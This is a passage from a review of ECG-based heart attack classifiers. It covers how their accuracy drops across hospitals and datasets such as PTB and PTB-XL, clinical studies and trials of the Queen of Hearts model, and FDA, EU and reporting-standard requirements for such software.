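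Much of the Trabzon model's problem on PTB-XL was its cut-off. The model ranked PTB-XL records fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.774, but it scored most infarctions below the cut-off. When Aydın and colleagues reset the cut-off using PTB-XL labels, sensitivity rose from 16.4% to 40.5% and balanced accuracy from 58.0% to 68.2%. Resetting the PTB-XL model's cut-off in Trabzon gained less than one point. A hospital could reset a cut-off with a modest number of its own labelled ECGs, but it would need a better model if resetting helped as little as it did in Trabzon.

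Neural networks also lose accuracy, as MFF-CNN did between PTB and PTB-XL, though they might transfer better than these conventional classifiers. Aydın and colleagues also cite a method based on changes in the signal over time, which scored 94.75% on PTB and 84.96% on a separate clinical dataset, so errors were nearly three times as common. *Domain shifts decrease the accuracy of machine learning algorithms* tested several kinds of model for detecting ischaemia, using 55,953 recordings from six public databases. The models had areas under the curve above 0.90 when trained and tested on the same database, but on other databases their sensitivity dropped substantially while specificity held fairly steady.

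The loss of accuracy is not always large. *Early detection of myocardial ischemia in 12‐lead ECG* reports 91.11% accuracy on the PTB database for a model trained on hospital data. This figure is probably more believable than most PTB scores because the model could not have learned the database's peculiarities.

A larger training set from the same source may not help much. In *End-to-End Platform for Electrocardiogram Analysis and Model Fine-Tuning*, Bickmann, Plagwitz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell anterior from inferior infarctions, first on one fold of PTB-XL and then on eight. They tested it on PTB-XL, on 1,000 cases from the American MIMIC-IV collection and on 94 from the emergency department in Münster, Germany. They measured performance by F1 score, averaged over the two classes and weighted by class size.

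| Test data | Trained on one fold | Trained on eight folds |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 0.853 | 0.938 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| Münster | 0.484 | 0.566 |

Training the network on eight times as much PTB-XL data closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score on PTB-XL, but only 7% of the gap on MIMIC-IV. The Münster scores come from 94 cases and are uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, so even the higher one may be no better than guessing. On a broader task, the extra PTB-XL data lowered the network's score at a Chinese hospital from 0.647 to 0.335.

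Some of these losses may come from the outside labels, which Bickmann and colleagues took from diagnosis codes in the MIMIC-IV and Münster hospital records. A code can reflect other tests, or a diagnosis that doctors only suspected, so a network may classify an ECG correctly and still be scored as wrong.

### Leaving one hospital out

Researchers with data from several hospitals can estimate how much accuracy a classifier will lose at a new hospital before they deploy it. They train on all the hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital in turn. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues checked how well this works, using 103,438 ECGs from five sources. Three sources were in China, one was in the United States, and the fifth combined PTB with PTB-XL because the two share an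 origin. The 17 labels covered rhythm, conduction and wave shape, but not infarction.

First they ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation on each source separately and compared the result with the model's performance on the other four sources. For a residual network, a common type of deep convolutional network, cross-validation overstated the average area under the ROC curve by 0.013 to 0.071, depending on the source. The overstatement was 0.053 for PTB with PTB-XL.

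They then set one source aside as the "new hospital" and used the other four to predict performance there, by ordinary four-fold cross-validation and by leaving out one source at a time. The table shows each method's average error across the five possible new hospitals. A positive error means the prediction was too high, and the SD shows how much the error varied between hospitals.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation: error (SD) | Leaving one source out: error (SD) |
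|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer network | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) |
| Boosted decision trees | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the performance of all four models. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates that were nearly right on average and slightly too low for the transformer. Some underestimation makes sense because each test model trains on three sources, while the final model trains on four.

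However, errors at individual hospitals varied widely around the average. The residual network's prediction for a single hospital was typically wrong by about 0.14, hardly better than the 0.16 for ordinary cross-validation. The transformer's typical error also barely changed, from 0.048 to 0.045, while the decision trees' fell from 0.076 to 0.026. Leaving one source out corrects the tendency to overestimate performance, but it can't reliably predict performance at a particular hospital. Five hospitals are also a very small sample. A simple 95% interval for the residual network's average error of −0.006 runs from about −0.18 to +0.16.

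The two neural networks in this study were versions of the winner and runner-up in the 2020 PhysioNet Challenge, where teams submit programs to be tested on data they cannot download. For example, the organisers published only the training part of the American source and hid the validation and test parts. This stops entrants from choosing a design by its test score, which anyone can do with fold 10 of PTB-XL. But a hidden test set from a hospital that also supplied training data is not external validation, and designs that had led the competition still lost accuracy when Leinonen and colleagues tested them on new sources.

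### Why scores fall

ECG machines differ in their hardware and in how they filter the signal, and a network can learn to detect these differences in the recordings. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify which of five sources an ECG came from, using the signal and the patient's age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always choosing the largest source.

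Hospitals also label ECGs differently. In the same data, 24% of the PTB and PTB-XL records have the label "left axis deviation", a tilt in the heart's electrical direction, compared with 0.6% of those from Shandong in China. The Shandong patients were about ten years younger on average, but a forty-fold difference is almost certainly due partly to how the readers label ECGs. Altman found a smaller gap for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, which was twice as common in PTB-XL as in a Chinese collection.

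Together, these two facts can inflate a score on pooled data. Suppose a program recognises the source of each ECG and ranks records only by how common left axis deviation is at that source. Based on the published counts, its area under the ROC curve would be 0.81 on the pooled data, even though it never examines the heart's axis. At a new hospital, the area would be 0.5. A real network also learns something about the axis, but ordinary cross-validation can't show how much of its score comes from that and how much from recognising the source.

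The two datasets also differ in their patients and in what counts as an infarction. PTB-XL's infarction group includes old infarctions and some records labelled only as injury to the inner heart wall, while the Trabzon patients had come to hospital with chest pain. A model trained on PTB-XL may have learned to find Q waves left by an infarction years earlier. Infarctions made up 37% of the PTB-XL records and 11% of those from Trabzon, so a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit the other.

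Aydın and colleagues could rule out missing measurements as a main cause because fewer than 0.1% of the values were missing in either dataset. They could not separate the other causes. That would require different data, such as ECGs of the same patients from two machines, or one set of ECGs labelled by readers from both hospitals.

### The case for small public benchmarks

The PTB database is still useful because anyone can download it and check claims based on it. Martin and colleagues could show that networks memorise PTB patients because the records are public and come with patient numbers. Outsiders cannot run such checks on private data, such as the 913,420 ECGs from Massachusetts General Hospital on which Berger and colleagues tested the prediction of heart failure. That set is far larger than any a PTB study has used. Berger and colleagues propose that hospitals keep such data and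 run other teams' programs on them.

Public data also save researchers work. To build their Turkish dataset, Aydın and colleagues needed a hospital's cooperation, a purpose-built labelling program and two cardiologists to review 1,955 records, of which they discarded 206 as unusable. A student can try a new network idea on PTB the same day. Because the PTB labels come from the reason for admission, researchers can also use the database to test whether a network finds infarctions that an ECG reader might miss, which they cannot do with PTB-XL.

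Ideas that work on PTB sometimes carry over to larger databases. Aydın and colleagues describe EvoMBN, a network whose developers used PTB to design its structure. It then detected infarctions on PTB-XL with 90.80% accuracy. This is a sensible use of a small benchmark, because the accuracy claim comes from the larger database.

Results on PTB are harder to compare between studies than results on PTB-XL, because PTB has no official folds. Even if studies agreed on folds, 200 people would be too few to distinguish classifiers with similar accuracy. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of patients, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 4.4 percentage points with PTB's 200 patients and controls, and about 1.6 points with the 1,513 infarction and healthy records in PTB-XL's test fold. A team can therefore use PTB to reject a classifier that scores ten points below a simple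 baseline, but not to choose between two that score 97% and 98%.

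## Studies in patients with suspected heart attack

Tests on public databases can show how well a classifier sorts stored ECGs. A hospital also needs to know how it performs on people who arrive with chest pain, many of whom have a heart problem other than a heart attack. Several studies have tested Queen of Hearts, a neural network from Powerful Medical, on such patients. A doctor or paramedic photographs a twelve-lead ECG with the company's smartphone app, PMcardio, which uses the model to check for signs of an acutely blocked coronary artery. When the model's largest US study appeared in October 2025, the app had European certification and was awaiting a decision from the US regulator, according to Powerful Medical (2025).

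### The US registry

When emergency staff suspect a STEMI, they "activate" the catheterisation laboratory, calling in a team that images the coronary arteries (angiography) and reopens any blockage. In *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations*, Herman, Mumma and colleagues collected 1,032 activations from three US hospitals between January 2020 and May 2024, then ran the model on each patient's first ECG. They counted an infarction as confirmed if angiography showed the lesion responsible and blood tests showed heart muscle damage. By that standard, 601 patients had an infarction and 431 did not.

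| | Infarctions flagged on the first ECG | Sensitivity (95% Wilson interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 553 of 601 | 92.0% (89.6% to 93.9%) |
| Standard triage | 427 of 601 | 71.0% (67.3% to 74.5%) |

The intervals are far apart, and the study has four times as many infarction patients as the PTB database. But all 601 patients eventually had an activation, which the registry requires, so staff must have recognised the other 174 infarctions later. For these patients, the model offers an earlier diagnosis rather than one doctors would have missed.

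Robert Herman, the first author, co-founded Powerful Medical and is its chief medical officer. The American College of Cardiology's news release *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes him only as a researcher at a Belgian hospital. In the author list in Powerful Medical's *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (2025), five other authors share Herman's second affiliation, presumably the company. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* names Bryn Mumma, a professor of emergency medicine there, as primary investigator. The paper's abstract does not name a funder.

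### What the 7.9% counts

The American College of Cardiology also reported a "false positive rate" of 7.9% for the model against 41.8% for standard triage, a fivefold reduction. The false positive rate is normally 1 minus specificity, so the model's specificity of 81.0% in the abstract means a false positive rate of 19.0%.

The abstract's fractions don't resolve this. It gives the 7.9% as 34 of 431 and the specificity as 431 of 531, although the study had only 431 patients without an infarction. The percentages are consistent if the model wrongly flagged 82 people, which is 19.0% of the 431 patients without an infarction and 7.9% of all 1,032 activations. The figure for standard triage also uses all activations as its denominator, since 431 is 41.8% of 1,032. The published confidence intervals are also consistent with this. The interval for the 7.9% is 6.4% to 9.6%, about the width that 1,032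 cases would give, whereas 431 cases would give a width of about 5 points.

The most likely confusion matrix for the model is therefore this one:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 601 patients with infarction | 553 | 48 |
| 431 patients without | 82 | 349 |

These counts give a false positive rate of 19.0% (95% interval 15.6% to 23.0%), and 13% of the patients the model flagged had no infarction.

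The fivefold reduction also comes from comparing two different measures. The 41.8% includes every false activation, whenever staff made it, while the 7.9% includes only the model's false positives on the first ECG. The abstract gives standard triage a specificity of 29.0%, or about 306 false alarms among the 431. If that figure refers to the first ECG, the false positive rate fell from 71% to 19%, which is still a large improvement. But 306 is also the abstract's count of false activations with negative blood tests, so the 29.0% may measure something else.

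### Infarctions that nobody suspected

The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* took its patients from activation logs, which leave out anyone whose blocked artery did not prompt an activation. Such patients are not rare. *Occlusion myocardial infarction in type I NSTEMI*, an analysis of a large international study, found a blocked artery in 31.3% of people with type I NSTEMI, in which a plaque in a coronary artery causes the infarction. Some of them will have had angiography later, without an emergency activation.

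Leaving out patients with blocked arteries for whom nobody activated the catheterization lab probably makes the model's sensitivity look too high. If the three hospitals had another 200 such patients and the model would have flagged half of them, it would have found 653 of 801 infarctions, or 82%. These patients would also gain the most from a better reading of the ECG.

Selection probably has the opposite effect on specificity. The 431 patients without an infarction had ECGs or symptoms worrying enough to call in an emergency team. Most people with chest pain have less misleading ECGs, so a model should have a lower false positive rate among them.

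Studies with broader selection fit both expectations. Marchetta, Granata and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, describe an earlier international test by Herman and colleagues on 2,222 patients, 489 of whom had a blocked artery. The model's sensitivity was 80.6%, compared with 32.5% for the standard ST-elevation criteria, and its specificity was above 90%. Al-Zaiti and colleagues built a different model for people with chest pain in ambulances. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, reports that this model's area under the ROC curve was 0.91 on held-out patients and 0.87 on 3,287 patients at two outside sites, where clinicians reached 0.80.

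### A second look at activations in California

Powerful Medical's *Independent retrospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-guided pathway* (2026) summarises a study of 495 activations at UC Davis Medical Center from 2020 to 2023. Angiography showed an acute blockage in 260 cases. The researchers compared the care patients received with a hypothetical pathway in which doctors also used Queen of Hearts.

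| | Standard care | AI-guided pathway | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.1% | 95.4% | −2.7 points (−5.0 to −0.3) |
| Specificity | 60.9% | 76.2% | +15.3 points (10.3 to 20.3) |

The gain in specificity is much smaller than the registry's 52 points, probably because the comparison is stricter. Standard care here gets credit for everything staff learned before the angiogram, including any reason to cancel it. When the researchers counted only the first ten minutes, specificity was 37.0% for standard care and 73.2% for the AI-guided pathway.

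The pathway would have deferred 43 of 347 emergency angiograms. Of those 43 patients, 36 had no blockage and 7 did, so for about every five people spared an unnecessary emergency procedure, one person with a blocked artery would have waited longer. With only 43 cases, the share of deferred patients who had a blockage could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Of the 248 blockages that both approaches identified, the pathway identified 67 earlier, usually by about 15 minutes, 3 later, and the other 178 at the same time.

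The company calls the study independent and states that the investigators had no financial interest in the developer, but Robert Herman is one of the seven authors, and the company's summary does not list a funder. Mumma is also an author, and UC Davis was one of the three hospitals in the US registry. The registry covers the same years, so many of the study's 495 activations are probably among the registry's 1,032. The study is useful for its stricter comparison, but it does not confirm the results in new patients.

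### Patients without ST elevation

The European Society of Cardiology study from March 2026 followed 1,490 patients at one hospital who had symptoms of a heart attack but no ST elevation on the first ECG, so it avoids selection by activation. Federico Nani of the Central Hospital in Bolzano, Italy, presented it at the society's congress on acute cardiac care. A certified smartphone model, unnamed in the press release, analyzed the same ECG in parallel with the clinicians.

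The model flagged 108 patients, 91 of them correctly, and missed 27 cases. Sensitivity was 77% (91 of 118; 95% interval 69% to 84%), and specificity was 99%.

According to the release, the model was correct in 84% of cases and human readers in 42%. The 84% is the model's positive predictive value (91 of 108). The 42% could be the share of the 283 angiograms that found a blockage (118 of 283), or it could be the human readers' sensitivity (about 50 of 118). If it is a sensitivity, the comparable figure for the model is 77%, not 84%.

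Only those 283 patients had angiography. Doctors used troponin levels to rule out a blockage in the other 1,207, so the count may omit a few blockages. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI outperforms conventional diagnosis for certain types of heart attacks* (2026) lists the funding as "None" and reports that Nani had nothing to disclose.

### Why the PTB scores are higher

Gupta and colleagues appear to have tested on equal numbers of infarction and healthy ECG windows, so their accuracy can be compared with balanced accuracy. The table lists it beside the clinical results.

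| Study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB, Gupta and colleagues, best 20 record-wise trials | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| PTB, Strodthoff and Strodthoff | 93.3% | 89.7% | 91.5% |
| US registry, model on first ECG | 92.0% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| UC Davis, AI-guided pathway | 95.4% | 76.2% | 85.8% |
| Bolzano, model on first ECG | 77.1% | 98.8% | 87.9% |

Strodthoff and Strodthoff's result, which counts every patient-wise fold, puts more than half of the drop from 99.4% to the clinical scores within the PTB database. Gupta and colleagues' patient-wise score of 97.8% would put only 1.6 points of the drop there, although that score may also come from selected trials. The networks differ too, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the testing method and how much from the difficulty of real patients.

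Differences between the patients could plausibly explain the rest of the gap. PTB controls are healthy volunteers, while the registry's 431 patients without an infarction were all suspected of having one. Martin and colleagues' PTB network flagged 60 of 70 records from people with other heart diseases, so a network trained on the usual task might do far worse than 81% specificity in the registry. But specificity can also be very high in real patients. It was 99% in Bolzano, where nobody had ST elevation and 92% had no blockage.

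The infarctions also differ in timing. Half of the PTB infarction records with a known date come from more than a week after the event, whereas the emergency task is to detect a currently blocked artery from the first ECG. The difficulty depends on whether the infarction shows clearly on the ECG. Marchetta and colleagues cite a network that Gustafsson and colleagues tested on emergency department patients from a dataset of 214,250 people. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.991 for STEMI but 0.832 for NSTEMI. Near-perfect scores are therefore possible outside small benchmarks for infarctions with an obvious sign on the ECG.

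For the others, the ECG may not contain enough information. In another study that Marchetta and colleagues review, a network's area under the curve for NSTEMI was 0.877 with the ECG alone and 0.978 when the troponin level was added. A PTB network that detects 99% of infarctions of every kind from the ECG alone would have to find signs that were not found in these much larger studies.

The reference standards differ too. The PTB label is the reason for admission, and it covers infarctions with and without a blocked artery. The clinical studies use angiography results, which also depend on how a blockage is defined. In *Occlusion myocardial infarction in type I NSTEMI*, the share of patients with a blockage ranged from 20.3% to 32.1% under alternative definitions. A model built around one definition scores lower under another. This is a concern for the US registry. In an editorial, Mohamad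 Alkhouli of the Mayo Clinic cautioned that the developers had trained Queen of Hearts to detect blocked arteries, while the study scored it on STEMI.

### From a correct output to a better outcome

In the registry and UC Davis studies, the researchers ran the model on old ECGs, so it didn't affect any patient's treatment. A patient benefits only if the output arrives in time, the doctor trusts it and changes the treatment, and the new treatment is better.

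The model's effect on patients depends on how doctors use it, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the registry, the model gave a negative output for 349 of the 431 people with false activations, but also for 48 people with infarctions whom staff did send for angiography. Doctors who trusted every negative output would avoid most of the false activations but delay treatment for up to 48 people. Doctors who used the model only to add activations would delay nobody's treatment, but they would not avoid any of the false activations.

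Earlier treatment may also bring less benefit than expected. Mashiah and colleagues say the key unanswered question is whether recognising a blocked artery sooner improves outcomes for patients without ST elevation. Some of these arteries reopen by themselves, and emergency procedures carry risks.

One way to test a model is to compare results before and after a hospital introduces it. Liu and colleagues did this in Taiwan with an alarm that combined symptoms, ECG and troponin. According to Marchetta and colleagues, the median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes. But the comparison involved 57 patients before the change and 32 after it, and other changes at the hospital could explain the eight-minute difference. With random assignment, such changes would affect both groups alike.

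### DIFOCCULT-3

The largest randomised trial involving Queen of Hearts is DIFOCCULT-3, at 18 heart centres in Turkey. It compares the usual approach, in which doctors use ST elevation to decide who needs an emergency procedure, with one in which they look for any available sign of a blocked artery. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI* lists a hospital in Istanbul as the sponsor and describes the trial as investigator-initiated, under the auspices of the Turkish Society of Cardiology.

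Each centre formed two teams of cardiologists, and a patient's treatment depended on which team was on duty. The investigators used separate teams because they considered it unethical to ask a doctor trained to recognise subtle blockages to ignore them on alternate days. When the blocked-artery team was on duty, the app displayed "OMI" (occlusion myocardial infarction) or "Not-OMI". On other days, it displayed an instruction to continue usual practice.

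The main outcome combines death from any cause and readmission to hospital for any reason, with follow-up of up to a year. The investigators wanted a 95% chance of detecting a 13% reduction in risk, which would take 3,185 independent patients. Patients of the same team are not fully independent, so they applied the same design effect as for several windows from one person. With 50 patients per team and a correlation of 0.015, it is

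1 + (50 − 1) × 0.015 = 1.735

This raised the requirement to 5,526, which they rounded up to 6,000.

The trial enrolled 6,007 patients, but the results reported so far concern secondary outcomes and a subgroup. Powerful Medical announced in October 2025 that patients in the AI-assisted arm had been treated up to five hours faster and had better short-term outcomes. Five hours is the most favourable case, and the announcement gives no average or confidence interval. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, a case report that discusses the trial, gives 2026 as the expected date for the one-year results. In October 2026, Marchetta and colleagues still described the evidence that such tools improve outcomes as limited.

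*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) includes a subgroup analysis of 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation. Among those with a blocked artery, the new approach identified 63.7% as needing immediate treatment. In the other arm, only 7.1% met the guideline criteria for a high-risk NSTEMI. The new approach had lower specificity, at 79.9% against 96.4%.

Some of the abstract's numbers are inconsistent. For example, it gives the 7.1% as 98 of 1,287, which is 7.6%. These errors are far too small to affect the finding on detection, but a difference between the arms might matter. The counts imply that 68% of the subgroup had a blocked artery in the standard arm and 58% in the other. If so, the two arms contained different kinds of patients. The entry rules could have caused this. Patients diagnosed with a blocked artery could join the trial even if later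 troponin tests were negative, and only one arm's teams were looking for blockages without ST elevation. Extra low-risk patients in that arm would make its death rate look better.

Even a clear reduction in deaths would not show what the model contributed, because the blocked-artery teams also used bedside heart ultrasound, very high troponin levels and their own judgment, and the cardiologist made the final decision. Doctors also knew which approach they were following, although the board that reviews the outcomes does not.

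### Trials of an AI alert

A trial of a simpler intervention reported a reduction in deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the trial, which included 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Physicians received an AI report on the ECG of each patient in the intervention group, and a warning if the model predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group died.

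The difference is 0.7 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the benefit could be very small. Most of the benefit came from patients whose ECGs the model had classed as high-risk. Their hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups over time, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), a reduction of about 31% in the death rate.

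This trial is stronger evidence of benefit than any accuracy score, but its model predicted death from any cause, so the trial doesn't show how well the model would detect a heart attack. The trial also needed nearly 16,000 people to detect a difference of this size.

The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* cites a randomised trial in which AI-assisted STEMI triage shortened the median time from arrival to reopening the artery in emergency patients. Faster treatment could plausibly reduce deaths, but a trial large enough to show a shorter wait may still be too small to show an effect on survival.

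A registered trial would test the effect of an AI tool, which DIFOCCULT-3 cannot isolate. According to the trial directory Syfrah, it is a one-to-one randomised study in patients who have symptoms of a heart attack but do not meet the ST-elevation criteria. The aim is to find out whether the tool leads to earlier treatment of blocked arteries and less death of heart muscle, as measured by peak troponin.

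## What regulators and reporting standards require

A company needs permission to sell a classifier for use on patients, even if a journal has published its accuracy score. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives that permission in the United States. In the European Union, a certification organisation called a notified body does so for most diagnostic software. Both base their decisions on what the software is for, how much harm its errors could do and how closely the test resembled real use, rather than on a table of required scores.

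### The authorisation of Queen of Hearts

In early September 2026 the FDA authorised Queen of Hearts, the model in the US registry and the DIFOCCULT-3 trial. Powerful Medical (2026) calls this the first FDA authorisation of an AI ECG product "designed to detect acute heart attacks requiring urgent cardiologist review". According to MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical's AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026), the model looks for STEMI and for "STEMI-equivalent" patterns, which are signs of a blocked artery other than the usual ST elevation.

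A positive output is therefore a reason to call a cardiologist, who decides on treatment. Powerful Medical warns in the instructions for its blocked-artery model that a negative result does not guarantee that the patient is free of heart trouble. The model detects only infarctions in which the responsible artery is blocked or narrow enough to limit blood flow, and the company has not tested it on anyone under 18. The usual PTB claim, by contrast, covers infarctions of every kind.

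The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for devices of low or moderate risk that fit no existing type. When it grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type and writes "special controls", the rules that every device of that type must meet. Other companies can then get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to the first one and meets the same rules. (The company's headline calls the decision an "approval", but the FDA keeps that word for its strictest route, which covers the riskiest devices.)

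The FDA judges the evidence a company submits, which may differ from the evidence it publishes. So the authorisation does not by itself confirm the 92% sensitivity from the registry that the American College of Cardiology publicised.

### Rules for software that flags heart conditions

The FDA published a second decision on heart software in the same month. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that an order effective 11 September formally classified "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The classification had already applied since August 2023, beginning with Viz.ai's Viz HCM, a program that analyses twelve-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. *Tempus ECG-PH (K253699)* (Innolitics, 2026) lists another company's ECG program that the FDA cleared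 under the same regulation in August 2026, before the order took effect.

Software of this type suggests that a patient may have one particular condition and needs further tests. It does not provide a diagnosis, and it does not cover rhythm disorders. Queen of Hearts must have a device type of its own, since the De Novo route is closed to devices that fit an existing one, and its special controls may differ. But the rules for notification software are a good guide to what the agency expects of an ECG classifier. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets them out in full. The main ones are these:

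- The company tests the software on real-world data from patients who represent the intended population, and these data are independent of the training data.
- The test data come from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data.
- There are enough cases in each important subgroup to give an estimate and a confidence interval. Subgroups include demographic groups, people with other illnesses and recordings from different ECG hardware.
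- The company explains how it established the correct diagnosis for both the training and the test data.
- It justifies its performance goals by the risks of the follow-up tests that a flag would lead to.
- It checks whether users misinterpret the output.
- The label gives the expected minimum performance and warns users not to rule out follow-up because the software found nothing.

The number of sites is the only fixed quantity in the list.

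### What the first device's test looked like

Viz.ai developed its program on 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 patients, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for internal validation. To prevent leakage, the developers applied a hash function to each patient's anonymous identifier. A hash function turns an identifier into an arbitrary-looking value that is always the same for that identifier. If that value determines which set a patient belongs to, all the patient's ECGs go to the same set, even those added years later.

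The main test used another 3,196 ECGs from three hospitals. Of these, 291 came from people with the condition, about twice the number of infarction patients in the PTB database, and 2,905 came from people without it, 56 times the number of healthy controls in PTB. Sensitivity was 68.4% (95% interval 62.8% to 73.5%) and specificity was 99.1% (98.7% to 99.4%).

A sensitivity of 68% would look like a failure beside the published PTB scores, and the FDA authorised the program anyway. Doctors use it alongside normal care, so the patients it misses are no worse off than before, provided nobody takes the missing flag as reassurance. (The FDA's summary gives a weaker reason. It cites the high specificity as protection against false negatives, but specificity measures only false alarms.)

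Specificity matters more for this use because the condition is rare. In the test set, 199 of the 224 people flagged (89%) had it. For a prevalence of 0.2%, the FDA's summary gives this share, the positive predictive value, as 13.7%. Among 100,000 people at that prevalence, the program would find about 137 of the 200 with the condition and raise about 860 false alarms. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 97.83%, the accuracy Gupta and colleagues reported for new patients, would find 196 of the 200 but raise about 2,170 false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of 8%.

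The subgroup results contain information that the overall score hides.

| Group | Cases with the condition | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's Hospital | 111 | 73.9% (65.0% to 81.2%) |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 107 | 70.1% (60.8% to 78.0%) |
| Salem Hospital | 73 | 57.5% (46.1% to 68.2%) |
| Men | 152 | 75.0% (67.5% to 81.2%) |
| Women | 139 | 61.2% (52.8% to 68.9%) |
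| Black patients | 31 | 64.5% (46.9% to 79.0%) |
| Asian patients | 15 | 73.3% (47.6% to 89.5%) |

The program missed 39% of the women with the condition and 25% of the men with it. The difference is 14 points, with an approximate interval of 3 to 24, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The intervals for the smaller groups are too wide to show whether the program works equally well for them. The test included two American Indian or Alaska Native patients, neither of whom had the condition, and the summary gives a specificity interval of 29.0% to 105.2% for them. The upper limit is impossible, but it matches the result of the Agresti–Coull formula, an approximation that works better in larger samples.

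The test had other weaknesses. Two of its three hospitals were in the Boston area and the third was in nearby Salem, although they were described as "geographically diverse." One cardiologist decided whether each patient had the condition, and a second checked only 60 cases. Patients with no recorded diagnosis and no imaging were counted as healthy if their notes didn't mention the condition. Some of these patients could have had it, and a correct flag for one of them would have counted as a false alarm.

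According to the summary, the cardiologist's review also included the Cornell and Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which are rules for detecting thickened heart muscle from ECG voltages. If they influenced the final diagnosis, the reference standard was not fully independent of the signal that the program analysed.

### FDA guidance and changes after release

Special controls are binding, but each set applies to only one type of device. In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in general. Companies don't have to follow the guidance if they meet the law another way. It covers what to include in an application and how to manage a device over its whole life. The FDA advises companies to keep test data independent of development data, report results with confidence intervals and by subgroup, and plan how they will monitor performance after release.

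The guidance builds on principles of good machine learning practice that the FDA published earlier with regulators in Canada and the UK. One principle is that training and test data should be independent, and it lists patients, sites and recording methods as possible sources of dependence. A patient-wise split addresses only the first of these, and in PTB the training and test patients would still share a clinic and a recorder.

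Accuracy can change when a hospital buys new ECG machines or starts treating different kinds of patients, but the special controls for notification software do not require a company to measure accuracy after release. Companies have a general duty to report serious harm, but a slow loss of sensitivity might go unreported because doctors may not find out which infarctions the software missed.

Retraining a model on newer data can restore or reduce its accuracy. One way to regulate retraining is a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it plans to make and the tests they must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. In June 2026, the FDA put a type of medical imaging software with such a plan into class II, the middle of its three risk classes (FDA, 2026).

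### European requirements

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. The usual class is IIa, but software belongs in class IIb if an error could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. The class also depends on whether the software makes the diagnosis or helps a doctor make it. The app that runs Queen of Hearts is in class IIb, according to Powerful Medical (2025).

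For all these classes, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer has to show that the output relates to the medical condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that it performs well in the intended patients. The manufacturer also has to justify how much clinical evidence it considers sufficient, and keep collecting data once the product is on sale. Like the FDA's rules, the regulation sets no minimum accuracy and no minimum number of patients.

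The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for medical AI that needs a notified body's review. Test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. These duties were not due to start for medical devices before August 2027.

### Checklists for researchers and reviewers

Reporting standards for academic papers are voluntary unless a journal enforces them. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. For an ECG classifier, TRIPOD+AI fits best if the output is a probability of infarction, and STARD-AI if the output is a yes or no that the researchers compare with a reference standard.

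TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI both require researchers to explain their sample size, describe how they divided the data, and report accuracy estimates with confidence intervals. A paper that reports only an average and an SD over repeated trials would not satisfy either. TRIPOD+AI also requires researchers to justify the sample size separately for developing and for evaluating the model, for which they can use the methods of Riley and colleagues, and to report confidence intervals for important subgroups. STARD-AI covers the source of the data and possible bias against particular groups in more detail than the older STARD checklist did.

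A checklist of this kind governs what researchers disclose. A team could test a network on 20 people, explain that no more were available, give an interval from 83% to 100% and still comply fully. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for people who review or use prediction models, is for judging the quality of the study itself. It has separate sets of questions for developing a model and evaluating it, and each set covers the participants and data sources, the predictors (here, the ECG signals), the outcome and the analysis. A serious flaw in even one of these areas normally means a high risk of bias overall.

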